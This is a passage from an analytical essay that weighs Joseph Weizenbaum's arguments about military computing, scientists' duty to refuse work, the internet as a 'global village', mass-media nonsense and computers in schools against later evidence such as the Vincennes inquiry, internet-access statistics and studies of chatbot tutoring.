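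One of his examples seems to be wrong. In a 1995 newspaper interview, he said that a software error had prevented a timely warning of the poison gas at Bhopal in India. The Bhopal plant had no computerised warning system, but the same company's plant in West Virginia had one that failed to give a proper warning of a smaller leak in 1985. He may have confused the two.

In a 2002 article for the computer magazine *CHIP*, which Matzat paraphrases, Weizenbaum extended the argument to machines that learn. People would show these computers solved example problems, and the computers would develop their own software from them. In complex cases it might be impossible to find out how they did it. Users could then only judge whether a result looked plausible, and he doubted that this would often be enough for responsible use. In 2026 researchers can trace some of the steps inside a large language model,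 but they cannot fully explain most of its answers.

The prediction has held up very well, though his doubt applies to some uses more than others. A user can test a computer's solution to an equation without knowing how the computer found it. A computer's judgement about which prisoner to release is much harder to check, because the wrong answer may look as reasonable as the right one.

### Computers and the military

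Weizenbaum thought that the armed forces had shaped the computer from the beginning. In *Das Verschwinden des Computers* (The Disappearance of the Computer), a talk at Ulm in May 2001, he recalled writing a paper on the influence of computers on society and then realising that the title should have been about the influence of society on computers. He argued that computers became small and light because the military needed machines that could fly, not because of a law of nature. He described a German missile from the Second World War, now in a Berlin museum, which had a television camera in its nose to guide it to the target, but whose electronics left no room for the explosive.

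This is a large part of the history, but not all of it, since Intel developed its first microprocessor for a Japanese maker of desk calculators. Weizenbaum's evidence was strongest for his own university, where the Pentagon at least partly funded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Laboratory for Computer Science. He explained what followed from this in a talk at a software festival in Munich in February 1991, during the Gulf War. CHIP Special's *Erstes European Software Festival* (1991) contains the full text as "Gegen die Prostitution des Geistes" (Against the Prostitution of the Mind).

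In the talk he described meeting a doctoral student on Harvard Square who was working on a program in which a cat on a screen throws a ball to a bear. A little girl tells the bear to say thank you when someone gives it something, and the next time the bear does so. Weizenbaum offered his own version, in which a fighter aircraft's computer reports a column of enemy tanks and the pilot tells it to fire the missiles next time without asking him. The military was paying for the student's work, and he agreed that one could see it that way.

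Weizenbaum's rule was that scientists who want to know how their work will be used should ask who is paying for it. That is a sensible first question, but the source of funding does not always determine the use. The Pentagon paid for Project MAC, the MIT programme in which Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, but ELIZA was never used in a weapon. His argument is stronger for image recognition, where he said the military would immediately take up any advance.

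The 2001 volume describes some of the systems Weizenbaum had in mind (pp. 107–109). In a "war room" at MIT, a man in an armchair asked aloud for a map of the Caribbean, chose a ship and said "Put that there", and the computer tracked his eyes to find the place. Another project, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, was meant to recognise whether a moving object was a tank and decide without human involvement whether to destroy it. The test vehicle that the Pentagon paid for in the 1980s only drove slowly along roads in Colorado and carried no weapons. Weizenbaum was describing the vehicle's intended purpose, and he was right to take it seriously before the machine could fulfil it.

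Weizenbaum also discussed the danger of leaving people out of such decisions in the 2006 book (pp. 32–33), using the example of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the Airbus over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Weizenbaum said that one man had to make the final decision with no time to think. He said the military responded by keeping the order to fire and automating the system to remove the man.

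The US Navy's investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty confirmed that the captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. But the investigators found that the ship's computer system had worked, and its records showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported it descending. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data. They recommended better training and a clearer display of altitude, and did not propose removing the captain from the decision.

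Weizenbaum's account is therefore wrong about the lesson the investigators drew. Someone who favours automation could use the case against him, because people got the altitude wrong when the machine had it right. The aftermath fits his thesis much better. Although everyone knew which ship had fired and who had given the order, the navy disciplined nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

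He was also troubled by how war looked to those who waged it. In Munich he spoke of the bomber pilot over Vietnam who pressed a button at 10,000 metres and could not hear anyone scream. The public was similarly distant from the Gulf War, since television showed symbolic explosions with no people in them (p. 113). At Ulm he linked these pictures to the word "efficient", which he defined as improving one quantity in a system at the expense of another. For example, a car factory becomes efficient by dismissing 50,000 workers. Similarly, a "clean" war saves the lives of one's own soldiers, and nobody on television counts the enemy's dead.

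The definition is useful because it makes people ask who is harmed. Weizenbaum spoke of hundreds of thousands of enemy dead against a handful on the other side, but later estimates of Iraqi military deaths are mostly in the tens of thousands, which is still an enormous imbalance. The pictures were not always bloodless, since a few days before his Munich talk television showed bodies from a Baghdad shelter that American aircraft had bombed. Technology can also reduce the distance he described. Drone crews may watch a man for days before they kill him, and some of them suffer for it afterwards.

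### What scientists should refuse

Weizenbaum concluded that scientists must refuse some work. To illustrate the kind of reason he had in mind, he described someone who finds a lost wallet and returns the money. That person could explain that keeping it might have led to trouble with the tax office, but people hope for a different answer, such as "that is how I was brought up". Weizenbaum had once called a plan to keep a dead cat's brain alive as part of a computer obscene, and when people asked why, he answered in the same way that one simply does not do it.

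This works well for the wallet, where nearly everyone agrees, but it doesn't help when decent people disagree. Disgust has also often misled them, as it did with the dissection of corpses. For weapons, Weizenbaum returned to his Klagenfurt test of day and night, under which making a missile more accurate was plainly night work. He also asked how soon the harmful use had to come. He suggested that a use a hundred years away might not count, but one within the scientist's own career would.

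The second duty concerned the choice of research. Talent and time are limited, so each generation can pursue only a few questions and must leave others to its children. Weizenbaum wanted society to list its needs, such as ending hunger and war and protecting the atmosphere, and choose its research accordingly (p. 131). He thought flights to Mars could wait. In Munich he called for a moratorium on projects costing about a billion dollars a year, including the giant accelerators of physics. The 2001 volume repeats the argument almost word for word, including the conclusion that there should be no absolute freedom of research (pp. 131–132). He opposed a dictatorship from above, but he thought that money already ruled science as a "bought dictatorship" and turned researchers into prostitutes of the mind.

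Every government that pays for science sets priorities, so the principle is less shocking than it sounds. But nobody knows beforehand which research will meet a need. While Weizenbaum was arguing for a delay to accelerators, Tim Berners-Lee was building the World Wide Web at CERN, the accelerator laboratory near Geneva. Stopping a project also does not by itself meet human needs. When the US Congress cancelled a giant accelerator in Texas in 1993, it had no list of such needs to spend the money on instead.

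Weizenbaum's own example of the CAT scanner, which makes X-ray images of the brain, has a similar weakness. He granted that the scanner had harmed nobody directly, but said that American doctors ordered scans for fear of lawsuits and that the cost kept hundreds of thousands of people from seeing a doctor. If so, the remedy is to reform medical insurance. He conceded that the fault lay with society, not the scanner.

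### The objections

The objection Weizenbaum heard most often was that someone else would do the work anyway. In *Kurs auf den Eisberg* he called this immoral and a good excuse for any crime (p. 23). His reply is sound, because a hired killer could say the same, but it does not show that refusing will help the victims. If a less careful engineer takes the job, the weapon may turn out worse for everyone. Weizenbaum could accept this because he believed that one may refuse for the sake of refusing, whatever it achieves.

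Yet Weizenbaum also argued from the consequences of refusing when people told him that one refusal was only a drop in the ocean. He said refusals would create a moral atmosphere and set an example for others, and in the 2001 volume he reminded computer scientists that modern war cannot take place without them (p. 106). He thought they could almost abolish it. They could if nearly all of them refused in every country, but he offered no way to bring that about. Even in Hamburg, where colleagues took his criticism seriously, the research had continued.

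If scientists on only one side refuse to do military work, their refusal can also help the wrong side. Einstein, a lifelong pacifist, urged the Allies to arm against Hitler and signed the letter to President Roosevelt that helped start work on the atomic bomb. Weizenbaum served in the weather section of the American air force during the Second World War. He never gave a clear rule for when a scientist should help an army. His test of day and night needs such a rule, because an aggressor and a defender can use the same missile.

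He is more convincing about his own conduct at MIT. Doctoral students brought him plans for part of a larger system. When he asked what the system was for, they said it belonged to the air force and its purpose was secret even from them. He asked how anyone could work on something without being allowed to know its purpose, and declined to supervise the work. The students could not defend themselves by saying that the future use of knowledge is always uncertain, because someone did know the use and they had agreed not to ask.

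Herbert Simon, co-creator of the General Problem Solver, gave him the most serious answer. According to Weizenbaum, Simon said that America has representative government, that elected politicians decide what happens to science, and that voters can replace them. Weizenbaum called this an abdication. It reminded him of German scientists under the Nazis who said that politics was not their business and that the Führer decided. He also quoted the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as saying "That's not my department", apparently without realising that the line comes from a satirical song by Tom Lehrer.

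The comparison with Nazi Germany omits the most important part of Simon's argument, that voters can remove the government. Weizenbaum could have made a better reply: voters cannot judge a secret weapon, and a parliament's right to fund one does not oblige any particular person to build it. But Simon's view is hard to avoid when a whole society has to rank its research, because someone must draw up the list of needs. Weizenbaum rejected both dictatorship from above and the rule of money, and he had complained about unelected speculators. That leaves the task to elected representatives, as Simon said, with scientists free to argue in public and to withhold their own labour.

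When Einstein asked Sigmund Freud in 1932 how to free humanity from war, Freud took a position close to Simon's and answered that preventing war was a task for statesmen. The psychoanalyst Horst-Eberhard Richter retold the exchange in a public dialogue with Weizenbaum in Vienna, recorded in the Bruno Kreisky Forum's *Einsteins Kampf für den Frieden* (2005). Weizenbaum agreed that psychoanalysis had little to offer here and said the same of computer science. He thought scientists owed the world their courage, but that their expertise gave them no formula for peace.

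In Vienna he also discussed why gifted people accept military work. He said they want money for a second car or a good school, and they enjoy hard problems, which Robert Oppenheimer, the leader of the atomic bomb project, had called "sweet". They also like to be near power. A director of Weizenbaum's laboratory once told him of fulfilling a long-held dream by getting into a taxi in Washington and saying, "The White House, please."

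Richter noticed how often Weizenbaum said "we must". He said that in his experience as an analyst, people change only when they come to want something, and that science is so attractive because it has nothing to do with duty. Weizenbaum replied that Richter used the word "must" a good deal himself, which did not address Richter's point. A young engineer who gives up a fascinating and well-paid project needs something else to do, and Weizenbaum said much more about what to refuse than about what to build.

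Weizenbaum came closest to an answer when he read out the one paragraph he would save from *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In it, he argues that people wrongly believe they can show civil courage only in world-shaking events. Such courage often takes the most effort in small situations, when they fear for their careers or fear people who seem to have power over them. Scientists can show it by asking at their next meeting what a project is for, even if they cannot abolish war.

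## The internet and the mass media in the speeches and the 2006 book

Weizenbaum's remarks about currency speculators, and about spreading responsibility until nobody has it, come from a lecture on the internet that he gave on 2 September 1996 at the opening of an international summer university in Osnabrück. The lecture fills pages 15 to 34 of the 2001 volume. Its title took up two fashionable phrases: the "information highway" that American politicians were promising, and "global village", which the media theorist Marshall McLuhan had coined for a world that electronic media had drawn together. Weizenbaum thought both metaphors misled people.

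### Who lives in the global village

Weizenbaum first asked who belonged to the village. According to Matzat's summary of the lecture, a member of the information society had access to the World Wide Web and a credit card, or at least a bank account. Most people had neither, including some in rich countries such as the United States. Almost every country had websites, but in many only a small minority could get online, which he considered undemocratic. In 2006 he added that the language of the web was English, which far more than half of humanity did not speak (p. 27).

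He was plainly right in 1996, when only about one person in a hundred used the internet. The International Telecommunication Union, ITU (2026), now estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world, are online. Two billion are still offline, mostly in poorer countries. 王 (2026) reported on the same study for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, noting that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries are online, against 32 per cent in low-income ones. Yet 97 per cent of humanity lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so most people who are offline could pick up a signal. They presumably lack a phone, money, schooling or a reason to go online.

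Weizenbaum thought people needed a bank account to join the network, but from 2007 Kenyans without a bank began to store and send money by mobile phone, so they got an account through the network. About four adults in five worldwide now have an account of some kind. Language is also less of a barrier than it was, because software translates most web pages well enough to follow.

By 2006 he also called the internet the most democratic of the mass media, in Matzat's paraphrase, and warned that a dictatorship would censor it (p. 31). This does not really contradict the lecture, because hardly anyone was online in 1996, even though anyone who gets online can publish, which was never true of television.

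### Signals, rain and knowledge

The highway metaphor also fails because, according to Weizenbaum, information does not travel unchanged as goods on a lorry do. In Erlangen in 2007, he told an interviewer that he could give him only signals. The listener turns them into information by interpreting them in light of his own life. If a farmer with hay in the field and a tourist with a museum ticket both read "rain tomorrow", they receive the same signal, but only the farmer learns that he has to hurry.

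According to Matzat, Weizenbaum drew here on the mathematician Claude Shannon, but Shannon used the word "information" quite differently. In Shannon's theory of 1948, a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. News of rain carries one bit if the chance of rain was one in two, and three bits if it was one in eight. The number doesn't depend on what the rain means to the listener, because Shannon deliberately left meaning out. His "information" is close to what Weizenbaum called signals, and the two senses of the word are easy to confuse when talking about an information society.

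In the 2001 volume Weizenbaum applied the distinction to machines (p. 12). A computer may display the words "it will rain tomorrow", and a person reads them as a forecast, but the computer does not know that it will rain. Nor does it get wet when it simulates a rainstorm. The philosopher John Searle had used the same comparison in 1980. In both versions it overlooks that some simulations are the real thing. A program that simulates addition does add, and a program that plays chess really plays it. The comparison therefore does not settle the disagreement about machines, which is over whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition.

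Weizenbaum's view of the internet relies only on the modest part of this argument. A server stores marks, which become knowledge when somebody understands them. The same is true of a library, and he compared the internet with the Library of Congress. His distinction therefore doesn't justify preferring books to screens, though it is a good reason not to confuse access to either with knowledge.

Weizenbaum also complained that most of what people had written down was not online. In his 2001 talk at Ulm, he described searching the internet for Passchendaele, the British offensive in Flanders in 1917, and finding nothing. He then searched for General Haig, who had planned the attack, and found five lines that mentioned it. He called the internet a destroyer of history, because people would come to believe that whatever was not in it did not exist. He could imagine the First World War disappearing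 from memory within fifty years.

Half of that time has passed, and anyone can now find more about Passchendaele online than most town libraries ever held. They can also learn that Weizenbaum's figure of at least 250,000 dead was too high and is closer to one side's casualties, including the wounded. Wikipedia was less than four months old when he spoke. Andrea Knaut and Stefan Ullrich, who introduced the talk in FIfF's journal in 2022, suggested that he would have been less gloomy if he had known of it, but withdrew the suggestion because of fake news.

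The search better illustrates another point he made at Ulm, that people can learn only if they can ask a good question. He went from finding nothing to finding five lines because he already knew who had been in command. He compared a good question to an experiment in physics, which is a question put to nature. The physicist has to know a great deal beforehand, including whether the answer will be a number such as 17 or a complicated drawing, and what to do with it afterwards. People who expect the internet to give the right answer to any question have skipped this preparation.

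Chatbots have removed much of the obstacle, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Someone who doesn't know Haig's name can type that there was a terrible battle in the Belgian mud, perhaps in 1917, and get Passchendaele, its dates and an offer to explain more. The gain is greatest for people with little schooling, whom Weizenbaum thought the internet could not help.

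A good answer helps less when the question itself is mistaken. A father who asks which app will cure his daughter's dislike of school may get an excellent list of apps, although he needed to ask what was happening to her there. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *weizenbaum and the society of the query* (2007), a review of the 2006 book, the media critic Geert Lovink predicted that search engines would soon accept questions in ordinary language, and that their makers would not question the habit of treating everything as a problem with an answer.

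### Ninety-five per cent nonsense

At Osnabrück, Weizenbaum asked his listeners to imagine beings in space who could receive television pictures from Earth. He wondered what they would think of people who had built satellites and used them to send such pictures. In 2006 he said it seemed almost a law of nature that every mass medium produces 95 per cent nonsense (p. 25), and he expected no better of the internet.

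Weizenbaum did not explain how he arrived at the figure of 95 per cent. The science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon had made nearly the same remark in the 1950s, using 90 per cent, but drew the opposite conclusion. Sturgeon argued that if most of everything is rubbish, the rubbish is no argument against science fiction in particular. The same reasoning applies to the internet. Readers need to be able to find the other 5 per cent, which on the internet is an enormous amount.

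According to Lovink, Weizenbaum blamed the lack of an editor for the flood of nonsense on the internet. Lovink did not want any professor or editor to decide for other people what counts as nonsense. He argued that library readers learn to browse and don't complain that there are too many books, and he wanted better search tools and more media literacy so that people could do the same online.

Weizenbaum thought the German word for media literacy, *Medienkompetenz*, was pompous, but he wanted much the same thing. He said that what people see on a screen is always the truth of whoever selected it, for some purpose (2006, pp. 23–24). Viewers therefore have to learn to listen as well as hear, and to interpret a text as well as decipher it (pp. 173–176). He thought that whether people would use machines to falsify pictures mattered more than whether the machines could do it. His point is still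 relevant now that anyone can make a convincing fake in seconds. The two men disagreed mainly about how much rubbish a reader can be expected to sort through.

Weizenbaum also criticised his own profession. At Osnabrück he said that the so-called knowledge explosion was really a nonsense explosion, because computers made the number of texts grow exponentially while real discoveries stayed few. He already held this view before the web existed. The heading of his 1987 interview with *Der Spiegel* was, in boltzmann-brain's translation, "It is an explosion of nonsense" (*Der Spiegel's 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum*). In his Mainz lecture of 2000 he partly blamed universities for forcing students and young professors to publish whether or not they have anything to say. In his earlier debate with Haefner, he described how researchers run thousands of data points through statistical programs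 and then hide an "unbelievably meagre idea" behind the mass of results (pp. 134–135).

Weizenbaum said at Mainz that some texts have no readers and others have no writers. MIT had programs that took a topic, searched for material first at MIT and then at other universities, and assembled a text from what they found. Five years later, three MIT students wrote SCIgen, a program that generated nonsense computer science papers, and a conference accepted one of them.

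On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, its announcement, called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". In October submissions rose again, to 42,152. These figures strongly support Weizenbaum's argument. The limit also does not address the cause he named, because young researchers still need long lists of publications as much as before.

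But the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in the same year are also texts that no person wrote. Weizenbaum assumed that such texts would have no meaningful content. That was a fair description of what the programs he knew at MIT produced, but it no longer holds in general, and a moderator now has to read a paper to find out whether it has any.

### "Virtually" together

In the 2006 book, Weizenbaum discussed the word "virtual" (pp. 140–144) using the idea of "plastic words" from the Freiburg linguist Uwe Pörksen (not the media scholar who interviewed Weizenbaum). According to Pörksen, scientists borrow these words from everyday speech and give them a special meaning. Journalists then carry them back into everyday speech, where they lose the special meaning without recovering the old one and survive as words that make the speaker sound clever.

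Weizenbaum feared that people who talked about virtual meetings and virtual spaces would forget that "virtually" used to imply "not". In older English, "it was virtually night" meant that it was not night but had every property of night that mattered for the purpose at hand. It might, for example, have been dark enough for a burglar. House of Ethics' *Islands in the Cyberstream*, a summary of the English translation, quotes his rule that if A is virtually B, "we know that A is not B". He said that the word was almost training people "to omit essential things". In the 1993 book he had made a similar point about "abstract", which comes from the Latin for pulling away and is related to "tractor" (p. 68). He argued that whoever abstracts pulls something away from reality and should remember what was left behind.

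This is an excellent rule for thinking, but it gives no way to judge which omissions matter. People know that a telephone call leaves out the other person's face and that a letter also leaves out the voice, yet they still phone and write.

When Wendt suggested that the internet lets distant people get to know each other, Weizenbaum disagreed. He said that they write messages back and forth and are actually occupied with their computers, so no human encounter takes place, only a "pseudo-encounter" (p. 30).

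His own theory of information weakens his argument here. If meaning comes from a person who interprets signals through their own life experience, then two people who write to each other are both doing this, as friends who wrote letters did for centuries. Mats Steen, a young Norwegian with a severe muscular disease, spent much of his time in the online game *World of Warcraft*, and his parents believed that he had no friends. When he died in 2014, they posted the news on his blog. Many fellow players sent messages, and several travelled to Norway for the funeral, so it would be odd to say that they had never met him.

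Studies of couples also make the claim hard to defend. Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2019 that about 39 per cent of American heterosexual couples who got together in 2017 had met online. Weizenbaum could reply that these couples soon met in person. A 2025 study by Marta Kowal and colleagues, who surveyed more than 6,000 people in 50 countries, gives him a little support. Those who had met their partners online reported somewhat less satisfaction and less love on average. However, the difference was small and may come from the kind of people who look for partners online. If online meetings were only pseudo-encounters, the difference would surely have been larger.

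The term "pseudo-encounter" suits conversations with chatbots much better. Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to DOCTOR, had nobody at the other end. Many people now confide in chatbots in the same way. They have a reason to ask whether these are pseudo-encounters, which Steen's friends did not, and the answer depends on whether the machine understands anything.

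### Language before computers

Weizenbaum told his audience in Ulm that within five years even politicians would recognise the networking of schools as a huge catastrophe. He argued that a school has limited money and hours, so whatever it adds displaces something else. In his example, the school buys computers, closes the library and dismisses the librarian. Schools therefore had to ask what mattered most, and he thought that in every country this was teaching children to speak, read and write their own language clearly. Without that, he said, they could not think critically or ask a good question of the internet or anyone else. He said that about a third of his carefully selected students at MIT could not write a full page of English.

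When people told Weizenbaum that children would need computers at work, he replied that computers would soon be hidden inside cameras, cars and washing machines. Electric motors are everywhere, he said, so nobody teaches children about them. He also described a transatlantic flight on a brand-new airliner, where the pilot showed him a fuse that the crew pulled out for a few seconds and put back if the main computer went wrong. The pilot had never heard the word "rebooting". Weizenbaum concluded that pilots can do their job without knowing anything about computers, as long as they know how to fly.

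That goes too far. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crews needed to know what the computer might do, even though they did not need to program. Most office workers are in a similar position. His own Osnabrück lecture raises another objection. If schools leave computers to the home, children who have none at home stay outside the village, which he had called undemocratic.

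Weizenbaum was not wholly against computers, and in the 2006 book he praised an IBM program that taught reading. He disliked the promise of learning without effort (pp. 180–181), and he wanted pupils to do real experiments instead of watching simulated ones. In 2005 he told a Potsdam newspaper that pupils who pieced essays together by copying from the internet would forget how to write for themselves.

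The evidence since then is mixed, but it supports Weizenbaum more than the politicians he was attacking. Peru gave hundreds of thousands of laptops to schoolchildren, and Julián Cristia and colleagues found no improvement in mathematics or language. Sweden, which had gone further than most countries in replacing books with screens, began paying for printed textbooks again in 2023. In the OECD's 2022 PISA tests, however, pupils who used devices for learning at school for up to an hour a day did better in mathematics than those who never used them, even after allowing for family background. This comparison cannot prove that the devices helped, since well-run schools may use them more sensibly.

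Chatbots make his worry about copied essays more pressing, but they are also the best hope of proving him wrong, because they can practise language with a child for hours. In Nigeria in 2024, a World Bank team ran six weeks of after-school English lessons with a chatbot and teachers, and the pupils' English clearly improved. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the chatbot's share of the improvement is unknown. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a stricter test in mathematics with nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the exercises than those without one, but scored 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and did about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised with only their books and notes.
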